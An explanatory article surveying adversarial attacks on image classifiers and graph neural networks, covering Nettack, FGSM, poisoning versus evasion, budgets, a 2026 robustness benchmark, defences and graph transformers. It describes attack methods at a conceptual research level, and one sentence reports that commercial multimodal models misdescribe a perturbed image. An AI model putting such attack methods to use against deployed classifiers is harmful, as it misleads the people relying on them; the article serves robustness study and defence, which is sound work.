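# Why adversarial examples carry over from deep neural networks to graph neural networks

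## Adversarial examples, graph neural networks and small changes to a graph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known cases involve deep neural networks that classify images. Graph neural networks (GNNs) work on graphs, which consist of things (nodes) joined by links, such as papers that cite one another or atoms that share a bond. GNNs classify a node, or a whole graph, by combining information from neighbouring nodes. Deliberate changes to a few links or node attributes can make them give wrong answers too.

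The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that an image classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. The altered pictures looked the same to a person, but the network labelled several of them "ostrich". The most familiar example is from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, choosing the direction separately for each value. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

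The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. With adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large, it got none right. Newer models have this weakness too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models that read both images and text, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describe a slightly altered image of a panda as a dog.

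Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images it usually contains every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This maximum-norm limit is the attacker's budget. It is also the only part of the formula that ensures $y$ is still the correct label after the change. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, and anyone can check this by looking at it.

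### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, which lists that node's attributes. In Cora, a citation network used in much of this research, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each row of $X$ records which of 1,433 words a paper contains. The task is to sort the papers into seven topics.

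The standard simple GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Each of its layers turns one table of node representations, $H^{(l)}$, into the next:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The first table, $H^{(0)}$, is $X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of degrees, where the degree $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including the one to itself. The normalised adjacency $\hat{A}$ has the entry $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ wherever $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and zero elsewhere. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$, a step called aggregation, replaces each node's row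 with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which the network learns in training, then recombines the features, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.

An invented graph of five papers shows the arithmetic. Papers 1, 3 and 4 each share an edge with paper 2, and paper 5 has no edges. The features are two words, "neuron" and "theorem". Paper 1 contains both, papers 2, 3 and 4 contain only "neuron", and paper 5 contains only "theorem". The two classes are neural networks and theory. $W$ is the identity matrix, so "neuron" counts towards neural networks and "theorem" counts towards theory. Paper 1's true class is neural networks.

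Counting the edges to themselves, paper 1 has degree 2 and paper 2 has degree 4. Paper 1 therefore gives itself the weight $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2}=0.5$ and gives paper 2 the weight $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 4}\approx 0.354$. Its score for neural networks is $0.5+0.354=0.854$. Its score for theory is 0.5, which comes from its own use of "theorem". The nonlinearity leaves both positive numbers alone. The margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is 0.354. A negative margin means a wrong answer, and very few changes are enough to produce one here:

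| Change to the graph | Neural networks | Theory | Margin of paper 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| Add an edge between papers 1 and 5 | 0.622 | 0.742 | −0.120 |
| Delete "neuron" from paper 1 | 0.354 | 0.500 | −0.146 |
| Delete "neuron" from paper 2 and add "theorem" | 0.500 | 0.854 | −0.354 |

The new edge in the second row brings in paper 5 and also raises paper 1's degree to 3, which cuts the weight on paper 1 itself from 0.5 to 0.333 and the weight on paper 2 from 0.354 to 0.289. Paper 5 enters with a weight of 0.408, the largest of the three, because it has so few edges. The example is designed to favour the attacker, since the target, paper 1, has evenly split words and had only one neighbour to offset paper 5's influence before the edge was added, but a real GCN layer does the same arithmetic.

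Kipf and Welling used two such layers and a final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

With two layers, paper 1 would also draw on papers 3 and 4, which are two steps away.

Sorting papers into topics is node classification, in which the network predicts a label for each node in one large graph. In graph classification, each graph has its own label. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that sorts drug molecules by function. The GNN computes node representations as before, then pools them into a single vector for the whole graph. Most work on attacks concerns node classification.

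Aggregation helps with node classification because of homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its topic. Older methods built this assumption into training by penalising different predictions for linked nodes. Kipf and Welling argued that an edge need not mean similarity, so they dropped the penalty and let the network learn from the graph directly. Some graphs show heterophily, in which edges often join nodes of different classes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on both kinds of graph. The homophilous graphs include Cora, and the heterophilous ones are Squirrel and Chameleon.

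### Kinds of attack

The attacker's problem on a graph has the same shape as on an image. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of such attacks on GNNs, pick a target node $v$ with correct class $y$ and look for an altered graph $(A', X')$ that solves

$$\max_{(A',X')} \; \max_{c\neq y} \; \left(\ln Z_{vc} - \ln Z_{vy}\right)$$

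subject to

$$\sum_{u,i} |X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<w} |A_{uw}-A'_{uw}| \le \Delta$$

The attack maximises the negative of the margin, measured in log-probabilities, subject to the budget $\Delta$. In the budget constraint, the first sum counts feature perturbations (changed entries of $X$) and the second counts structural perturbations (added or removed edges).

The formula doesn't specify when the attack happens. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it, and so has to anticipate the weights that training will produce. Attacks on images are usually evasion attacks. For a graph like Cora, the two are harder to separate, because training uses the entire graph, including the edges and words of the papers whose topics the model will later predict.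 Zügner and colleagues therefore regard evasion as unrealistic in this setting and focus mostly on poisoning.

The distinction matters for explaining why a model fails as well as for realism. A poisoned model may fail because the altered graph misleads it during prediction or because training on that graph gave it bad weights. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, describes a poisoning attack on overall accuracy in which bad weights caused the failure. A model trained on the altered graph did badly even on the original graph, while a model trained on the original graph lost almost no accuracy on the altered one. Evasion experiments are therefore a cleaner test of whether a trained GNN is sensitive to small changes in its input.

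Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the effect of any change. An attacker who has the training data but not the weights can train a surrogate model, develop an attack against it and use that attack on the real target. Ngo and colleagues call this the gray-box setting. Such attacks depend on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues had already found transferability between image classifiers with different layers and different training data. An attacker with even less information can only submit altered graphs and observe the model's outputs. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for this setting.

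Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, uses a two-layer GCN with the nonlinearity removed as a surrogate model. Without the nonlinearity, the two weight matrices merge into one, and the scores before the softmax become $\hat{A}^2 X W$. For this linear model, Nettack can compute exactly how each permitted change would affect the target. It makes the most damaging change, recomputes the effects, and repeats until the budget runs out.

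Finally, attacks differ in where they change the graph. A direct attack alters the target's own edges or features, as in the second and third rows of the table. An attack through neighbours, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, leaves the target alone and alters other nodes, as in the fourth row. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change the verdict on another account that the fraudster doesn't control. Real attackers vary a good deal in what they can change, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many published attacks assume the attacker can rewrite arbitrary edges, which a real adversary may not be able to do.

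### What "small" means on a graph

Under the maximum-norm limit, an image attacker may change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by much. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and all of them can shift at once by an amount too small to see. In Cora, an edge between papers or a word in a paper is either present or absent, so the smallest possible change is one whole edge or one whole word. The budget therefore limits how many entries change, and each change is as large as it can be. This count is called the $L_0$ norm, though it is not strictly a norm.

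Some graph datasets describe nodes by continuous measurements, so an attacker can spread tiny changes over many entries, much as on an image. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) counts flips in Cora's word features. For the continuous features of PubMed, another citation network, it uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A flip changes an entry by exactly 1, so for binary features the squared Frobenius norm equals the number of flips. Replacing the count with the norm makes the mathematics much easier, but it allows fractional changes, which are impossible in a real binary graph.

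Discreteness also makes it harder to search for an attack. An image attacker can follow the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each pixel. On a graph, the gradient gives the effect of adding a small fraction of an edge, but the attacker has to add the whole edge. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true change in loss and found that they often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Trying every combination of changes is impractical, since Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, each of which is an edge to add or remove, and about $5.5\times10^{30}$ ways to choose five of them. Practical attacks therefore choose changes greedily or solve a relaxed version of the problem. These methods can miss changes that would work, so a failed attack does not prove that a node is safe.

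It is also unclear whether to compare the number of flips with the size of the whole graph or with the size of the target's neighbourhood. One new edge adds about 0.02% to Cora's total, but the average paper in Cora has only four edges, so the same change enlarges its neighbourhood by a quarter. In their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target had edges, plus two. For a typical paper that is six changes, a tiny fraction of the graph but enough to remove all its links and add two false ones. Günnemann describes the common remedy of setting a local budget for each node alongside the global one.

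No one can look at two graphs with thousands of nodes and confirm that they are effectively the same, as one can with two pictures of a panda. Zügner and colleagues tried to use statistics instead. They accept a structural change only if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the old and new degree distributions, and they add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur alongside words the paper already has. Without the second rule, their attack added "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, which a reader might well notice. Dai and colleagues instead limit the number of changed edges and allow changes only near the target. These rules make a change hard to spot, but they do not guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

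Finally, changing one node's edges or features can affect the predictions for other nodes. An image classifier handles each picture separately, so the only way to change its answer on a picture after training is to alter that picture. Graph classification treats molecules separately in the same way. In node classification, however, all the predictions come from one shared graph. In the five-paper example, adding an edge between papers 2 and 5 changes neither the edges nor the words of paper 1, but it lowers paper 1's margin from 0.354 to 0.316 because paper 2 now has a higher degree and so gets less weight. In a two-layer GCN, the edge would also let the word "theorem" in paper 5 affect the prediction for paper 1.

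Because of this dependence, nobody could say in advance whether GNNs would share the weakness of image classifiers. Zügner and colleagues called the answer "not foreseeable" in 2018. A prediction based on many nodes might be more robust than one based on a single input, since an attacker would have to outweigh all the unaltered neighbours. But the links that carry the neighbours' evidence also carry their errors, so one manipulated node might affect many others. In the five-paper example, paper 1's own words leave it exactly tied between the two classes. Its edge to paper 2 tips it into the correct class, but an attacker can undo this by rewriting paper 2.

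## How easily graph networks are fooled

In 2018 Zügner and colleagues used Nettack to find out whether a node's neighbours would protect it, and the neighbours turned out to help very little. They ran the attack on three graphs: Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers; Citeseer, another citation network; and PolBlogs, which links 1,222 political blogs. For each of five random splits of the data, they picked 40 target nodes that the surrogate model classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and the remaining twenty were random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. After each attack they trained a new network on the altered graph and checked its prediction for the target. These are the shares of targets that the new networks classified correctly:

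| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack through neighbours | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Although the random attack uses the true classes to connect each target only to nodes of a different class, it left 61% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified, while Nettack left 1%. As with images, the choice of change matters far more than the amount. Random edges did more damage on PolBlogs, probably because the budget grows with the number of links and the average blog there has 27.

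Nettack's attack through neighbours could alter only five random neighbours of the target. It worked on some Cora-ML targets but on few of the densely linked blogs. It also required the attacker to see about 75% of the graph, whereas a direct attack still did serious damage when the attacker had seen only the 10% nearest the target.

DeepWalk is a shallow embedding method with no aggregation layers. It learns a vector for each node from random walks along the edges, ignoring node features, and a simple classifier then predicts labels from those vectors. Nettack used a linear surrogate of a GCN to choose which edges to change, yet those changes cut DeepWalk's accuracy on the target nodes from 0.82 to 0.02. The fragility of GCNs therefore can't come entirely from the details of their layers, and part of it must come from relying on edges as evidence at all.

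Zügner and colleagues also broke the results down by degree. After the attack, 0.3% of targets with one to five edges were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of targets with more than 100. Having many neighbours helps more than these figures suggest, because the attacker's budget grew with degree. An attacker could make 102 changes around a target with 100 edges and only three around a target with one.

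### Trying every edge

An attack budget of degree plus two does not show how many nodes can be flipped by changing just one edge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this by brute force in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a two-layer GCN, fixed its weights, and tried every possible single-edge change at every node. They used the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers, so each paper went through 2,484 trials. This test needs no surrogate or greedy search, and it finds any single-edge change at the target that alters the prediction.

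| Change allowed | Cora, nodes flipped | Citeseer, nodes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Add one edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

Adding an edge had a far larger effect than deleting one, as expected when a network averages over a node's neighbours. The last two rows are identical, so adding an edge could flip every node that deleting one could. Some of the flipped nodes looked very secure. One Cora paper had a degree of 12, and every paper within two steps of it shared its class, but a single false link still flipped it.

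Chen and colleagues counted any change in the predicted class, which would include a change from one wrong answer to another. Such changes can't account for much of the result on Cora, where their GCN classified 86.6% of the test papers correctly. Even if every misclassified paper were among those flipped, one edge would still have flipped roughly 76% of the correctly classified papers.

The more important limit is that the test measures whether a damaging edge exists but gives little evidence of whether an attacker would find it. The search uses the trained network itself and makes thousands of attempts per target. It can also link the target to any paper in the graph, however odd the citation would look.

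### The 2026 benchmark

Most earlier studies had attacked networks with fixed, untuned settings, so Ngo and colleagues tuned theirs to make them more like the networks people deploy. They used 354,501 of their 453,461 training runs to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate) and the other 98,960 to evaluate attacks.

The attacks are gray-box, with budgets of one to five edges regardless of the target's degree. Each run targets 50 nodes that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the largest margins and the smallest margins, plus ten random nodes. The seven attacks are six published methods, including Nettack, and a naive baseline that the researchers invented as a sanity check. The baseline uses no model and either links the target to a well-connected node from a random sample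 or removes a link to a neighbour chosen by a simple count of features.

The table shows the percentage of targets that a tuned GCN misclassified in the evasion setting. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) picks edges using the gradient of a surrogate GCN. The first three graphs are homophilous, and the last two are heterophilous.

| Graph | Nettack, 1 edge | Nettack, 5 edges | FGA, 1 edge | FGA, 5 edges | Naive, 1 edge | Naive, 5 edges |
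|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 64.7 | 13.2 | 32.1 |
| Citeseer | 28.1 | 59.7 | 25.5 | 58.3 | 15.2 | 42.1 |
| PubMed | 33.7 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 58.0 | 10.9 | 23.6 |
| Squirrel | 1.9 | 2.1 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 24.9 | 71.5 |
| Chameleon | 3.1 | 6.3 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 66.5 |

On the citation networks, changing one edge fools the GCN on about three in ten targets, and changing five fools it on about six in ten. This is still a serious weakness, but well short of the near-total failure in 2018. Training the model on the altered graph doesn't undo the damage. Averaged over the three citation networks and four kinds of GNN, Nettack's success rate with one edge was 27.8% when the graph was altered after training (evasion) and 32.5% when it was altered before training (poisoning).

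Nettack, the strongest attack overall on the citation networks, fails almost completely on the two heterophilous graphs, which consist of Wikipedia pages and the links between them. But FGA fools the GCN on Squirrel on 62% of targets with a single edge, so testing only Nettack would wrongly suggest that this model is robust. Further edges raise the misclassification rate less on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones. Averaged over all attacks and undefended models, the rate rises from 34% with one edge to 47% with five on heterophilous graphs, and from 28% to 52% on homophilous graphs.

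The choice of GNN makes a small difference. GraphSAGE, a GNN with a different aggregation step, held up best on the citation networks. Across all budgets, poisoning with Nettack fooled it on 48% of targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three kinds. A large graph does not give much protection either. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, an attack that searches only a small area around the target fooled a GCN on 37% of targets with one edge and 59% with five. However, only three of the seven attacks finished on this graph within the 120-hour limit.

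### Why the rates differ

For a GCN on Cora with fixed weights, Chen and colleagues report that about 80% of nodes can each be flipped by changing one edge. The most successful attack in the benchmark, a gradient method called PR-BCD, reaches 32%. Much of this gap comes from how the edge is chosen. Exhaustive search succeeds if any of 2,484 changes works, while an attack that uses a surrogate must pick one edge using another network's weights. If that edge fails, the attack counts as a failure, even if a different edge would have flipped the node. The benchmark's rates are therefore a lower bound on how fragile these networks are, and a better guide to what an attacker with limited knowledge can achieve.

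The choice of targets also has a strong effect, mainly through degree. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of three leading attacks on four undefended GNNs in the evasion setting:

| Degree of target | Cora, misclassified | Citeseer, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is steep overall but not perfectly smooth. On Cora the rate climbs back to 47% at degree 12, though the results there vary widely between runs. In the poisoning setting on the citation networks, the attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets.

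A study can therefore raise or lower its reported success rate by changing the mix of targets. Suppose an attack fools a network on 70% of ordinary nodes and 10% of highly connected ones. The success rate is 70% if the sample has no highly connected nodes, but 58% if they make up a fifth of it. When Ngo and colleagues used degree as one criterion for choosing targets, success rates fell by a similar amount, 9.8 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 27 points, for another gradient method, PGD, against a GCN on PubMed.

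Ngo and colleagues conclude that studies which ignore degree systematically overstate the fragility of GNNs. Whether such studies do so depends on what they are trying to measure. Cora has about 2,200 test papers, and the ten with the highest degree are less than 0.5% of them but 20% of the benchmark's targets. A random sample is therefore better for estimating what fraction of Cora's papers an attacker could flip, and it would give a higher figure. The benchmark's mix is more informative about well-connected nodes, and Ngo and colleagues point out that many real networks have much higher average degrees than Cora.

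Degree doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues also ran Nettack against a GCN with fixed weights, on 1,000 random test nodes and with budgets of one to five edges. They summarised the results as

$$\sum_{q=1}^{5} q \, p_q$$

where $p_q$ is the accuracy after $q$ changes. A network that never made a mistake would score 15. On Cora the GCN scored 2.05 against direct attacks and 9.50 against attacks that left the target's own edges alone. The benchmark's figures for direct Nettack attacks on a GCN, again on Cora and with fixed weights, work out at 6.3. Yet leaving degree out of the target selection changes those particular figures by at most seven percentage points, which is too little to close the gap. The ten targets with the largest margins may account for some of the rest, since a random sample would contain few nodes that are so hard to flip.

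Tuning the victim matters less on average, and it can raise or lower the attack's success rate. Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed success rates by about five percentage points on average and by up to 19 in individual cases. Tuning sometimes made networks harder to fool on PubMed, but tuned networks were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, so good accuracy on unaltered data is evidently not a guide to robustness.

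The last difference is the budget, the number of changes the attacker may make. Nettack's original budget grew with the target's degree, which cancelled most of the protection that a high degree gives. With at most five changes, that protection is clear. The two results are compatible because a highly connected node withstands a few false edges but is misclassified when their number approaches the number of true ones.

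### Models with defences

Ngo and colleagues ran the same attacks on models that other researchers had designed to resist them. GNNGuard was the most effective on the citation networks. It compares the nodes at either end of an edge and gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. Averaged over all attacks, it misclassified 5.5% of targets after one changed edge and 17.6% after five. RobustGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution to absorb disturbances, misclassified 29% after one and 56% after five, which is no better than the averages for undefended networks.

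Some defences resisted sophisticated attacks better than crude ones. GRAND, for example, trains the network to give consistent answers across randomly thinned copies of the graph. Its average misclassification rate was 20% with one edge and 41% with five, but the naive baseline fooled it on 34% of Cora targets with one edge and 72% with five. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences designed against optimised attacks may not generalise to simple ones.

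A very low misclassification rate can also be misleading. GNNGuard's rate on Chameleon was zero under every attack and budget because it had removed all the edges. It keeps only edges between similar pages, and linked pages on Chameleon are usually dissimilar. Without edges, it is in effect an ordinary network that classifies each page by its own words. Changing an edge can't affect it, but it also can't use any information the links might contain.

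Only one attack in these tests took the defence into account, a version of PR-BCD aimed directly at two of the defended models. It did about as well as the standard version. On Cora, changing one edge fooled ElasticGNN on 24.8% of targets with the adapted attack and 24.7% with the standard one. Ngo and colleagues did not try attacks designed to get round each defence's central mechanism. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them, so the low rates for GNNGuard may not hold against such an attack.

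### Changing features instead of edges

Feature perturbations have received less attention, and the two main measurements of their effect are hard to reconcile. In 2018 Zügner and colleagues compared versions of Nettack that could change only edges, only words, or both. For the same number of changes, changing edges shifted the surrogate's output more than changing words. Changing both had the largest effect and needed only about three changes to cause a misclassification. The ten most frequently changed words in each class accounted for roughly half of all word changes. In papers on neural networks, these included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", which are typical of a neighbouring topic.

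In a newer test from the benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of five attacks on the citation networks. The results were almost the same as for edges. With one change in the evasion setting, the feature version of Nettack fooled a GCN on 29.3% of Cora targets, compared with 29.6% for the edge version. With five changes, the rates were 63.3% and 63.7%. Feature attacks also succeeded more often on low-degree targets (95%) than on high-degree ones (12%).

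This close agreement is surprising because one would expect an added edge to have more effect than a feature change, as it did in 2018. A new edge brings in another paper with all its words, while a feature change alters one entry out of more than 1,400. Ngo and colleagues don't state whether the feature versions kept the edges fixed. If they didn't, the similarity would be easy to explain, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether one changed word is as dangerous as one changed edge. The 2018 comparison, which did separate the two, is better evidence that edges are the weaker point, at least for binary word features.

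### Whole graphs and graph transformers

All the results so far concern the labels of single nodes in one large graph. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) also tests the classification of whole graphs, and it uses a newer type of network, the graph transformer. A GCN passes information only along edges, whereas each node in a graph transformer can draw on every other node, with learned weights that set how much it takes from each. Most graph transformers also receive positional encodings, which are numbers, computed from the edges, that describe a node's position in the graph, such as its distance from other nodes.

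These encodings make the models harder to attack. The distance between two nodes is a whole number of steps, so it can change abruptly when an edge is added, leaving an attacker no gradient to follow. Foth and colleagues replaced such components with smooth approximations that match the original output on any real graph and interpolate between graphs. They used these approximations in white-box evasion attacks, searching for damaging changes and then testing them on the original model. The study covers five graph transformers and compares them with GCNs and other conventional GNNs.

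The most realistic test used two collections of news stories, one political and one about celebrities. Each graph is a tree of retweets, with the story at the root and users at the other nodes. The model classifies the story as real or fake. The attacker can only add users from other trees, along with their features, as if they had also shared the story. It can't alter existing retweets or invent users. Changes amounting to 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy, which with two possible answers would make even a perfect model no better than random guessing.

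Some of the transformers did considerably worse than the GCN in this test, but one called SAN was surprisingly robust on both collections. It may be less robust than it appears, because the attack on SAN relies on a rougher approximation than most. On another dataset, changes computed for a GCN and reused on SAN did more damage than the attack designed for SAN. Foth and colleagues allowed for this by reporting the strongest of several attacks, including reused ones, but a better attack on SAN may still exist.

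The other dataset, Reddit Threads, contains graphs of users who replied to one another, and the task is to tell whether a thread is a discussion. The nodes have no features, so the model can use only the edges. For most models, accuracy fell almost to zero when the attacker could change up to 80% of the edges. A change that large may well turn a discussion into something else, so the comparison with random search is more informative. Given the same number of attempts, random search did little damage however many edges it could change, so these models tolerate a lot of arbitrary rewiring and fail only when the changes are chosen to fool them.

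Transformers did better on CLUSTER, a node classification test. Each graph has six artificial groups of nodes with one labelled node per group, and the model has to assign the other nodes to groups. When attacks could change up to 5% of the edges, all the transformers stayed more accurate than the conventional GNNs, though they had also started out more accurate. Even random changes hurt every model on this task. The strongest attacks mostly changed edges at the six labelled nodes, which hold nearly all the information about which group is which.

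Foth and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked graphs as well as clean ones. They applied it to a GCN and to Graphormer, one of the most fragile transformers in their tests. On the fake-news task, the GCN gained little, while Graphormer improved so much that it became far more robust than the GCN. Their explanation is that a transformer can learn which nodes to draw on and so ignore suspicious ones. In a GCN, each neighbour's weight depends only on node degrees, so training can't change it.

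## Linearity and high dimension in ordinary networks

Most explanations of adversarial examples come from work on images done years before anyone attacked a GNN. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that deep networks are so nonlinear that small pockets of misclassified inputs lie close to almost every image, much as a rational number lies close to every real number. They didn't explain why training would create such pockets. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that the networks are too linear, and that even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

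### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Write $x$ for the list of $n$ pixel values and $w$ for the list of weights. A change $\eta$ to the image then moves the score by $w^\top\eta$:

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose the score is positive and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Pixel $i$ then lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the total drop is

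$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and $m$ is their average. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

Suppose a classifier whose weights are all $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ gives a score of 4 to an image of 100 by 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.05$ can lower the score by $0.05 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 5$, to $-1$, which changes the class. If the attacker chose each pixel's direction by tossing a coin, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only $0.05 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$. Choosing the directions well makes the same amount of change a hundred times more effective. This is a good explanation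 of why Szegedy and colleagues needed much more random noise than adversarial change to do the same damage.

The linearity argument is weaker as an explanation of why high dimension should be dangerous. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the original score also grows with the number of pixels. If each pixel in the example is replaced with a two-by-two block of identical pixels and the weights stay the same size, the attack can lower the score by 20, but the score itself rises to 16. The attacker needs an $\varepsilon$ just above 0.04 at either resolution.

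Tanay and Griffin checked this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell 3s from 7s, once at the original size and once with the images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both versions misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. They had to change the small images by a Euclidean distance of 4.6, and the large ones by 31, to get 99% of the digits misclassified. Both figures work out to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

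A little algebra shows what matters instead. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that flips the answer is the score divided by $\|w\|_1$. When all the weights are the same size, this equals

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}} = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_1} = r\,|\cos\phi|$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square pixel value and $\phi$ is the angle between the image and the weights, with both treated as arrows in $n$-dimensional space. The number of pixels has cancelled out. A tiny change is enough when $\cos\phi$ is close to zero, which means that the score depends on only a faint part of what is in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had this in mind when they compared the effect to "accidental steganography", the hiding of a message inside a picture. Dimension still matters indirectly, because two random directions in $n$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{n}$. In high dimension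 a classifier can easily end up with a small cosine by chance, but good training can give it a large one.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but they consist mostly of linear parts. The usual nonlinearity, which sets negative numbers to zero, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A network of such units is piecewise linear: the space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers favour nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. They reasoned that the best attack on a linear model should therefore also work well on a deep network. Replacing the loss by its tangent at the image $x$ and repeating the derivation above gives

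$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ in place of the weights of a linear model. It produced the altered panda and needs only one backward pass per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several kinds of classifier, including softmax regression, maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Softmax regression is a linear classifier with one score per class. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network is far from linear, since it responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. One of the datasets they used, CIFAR-10, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

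| Classifier | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Maxout networks of this kind misclassify only about 1% of unaltered MNIST digits. The RBF network also made many mistakes under attack, but its confidence in them was almost zero.

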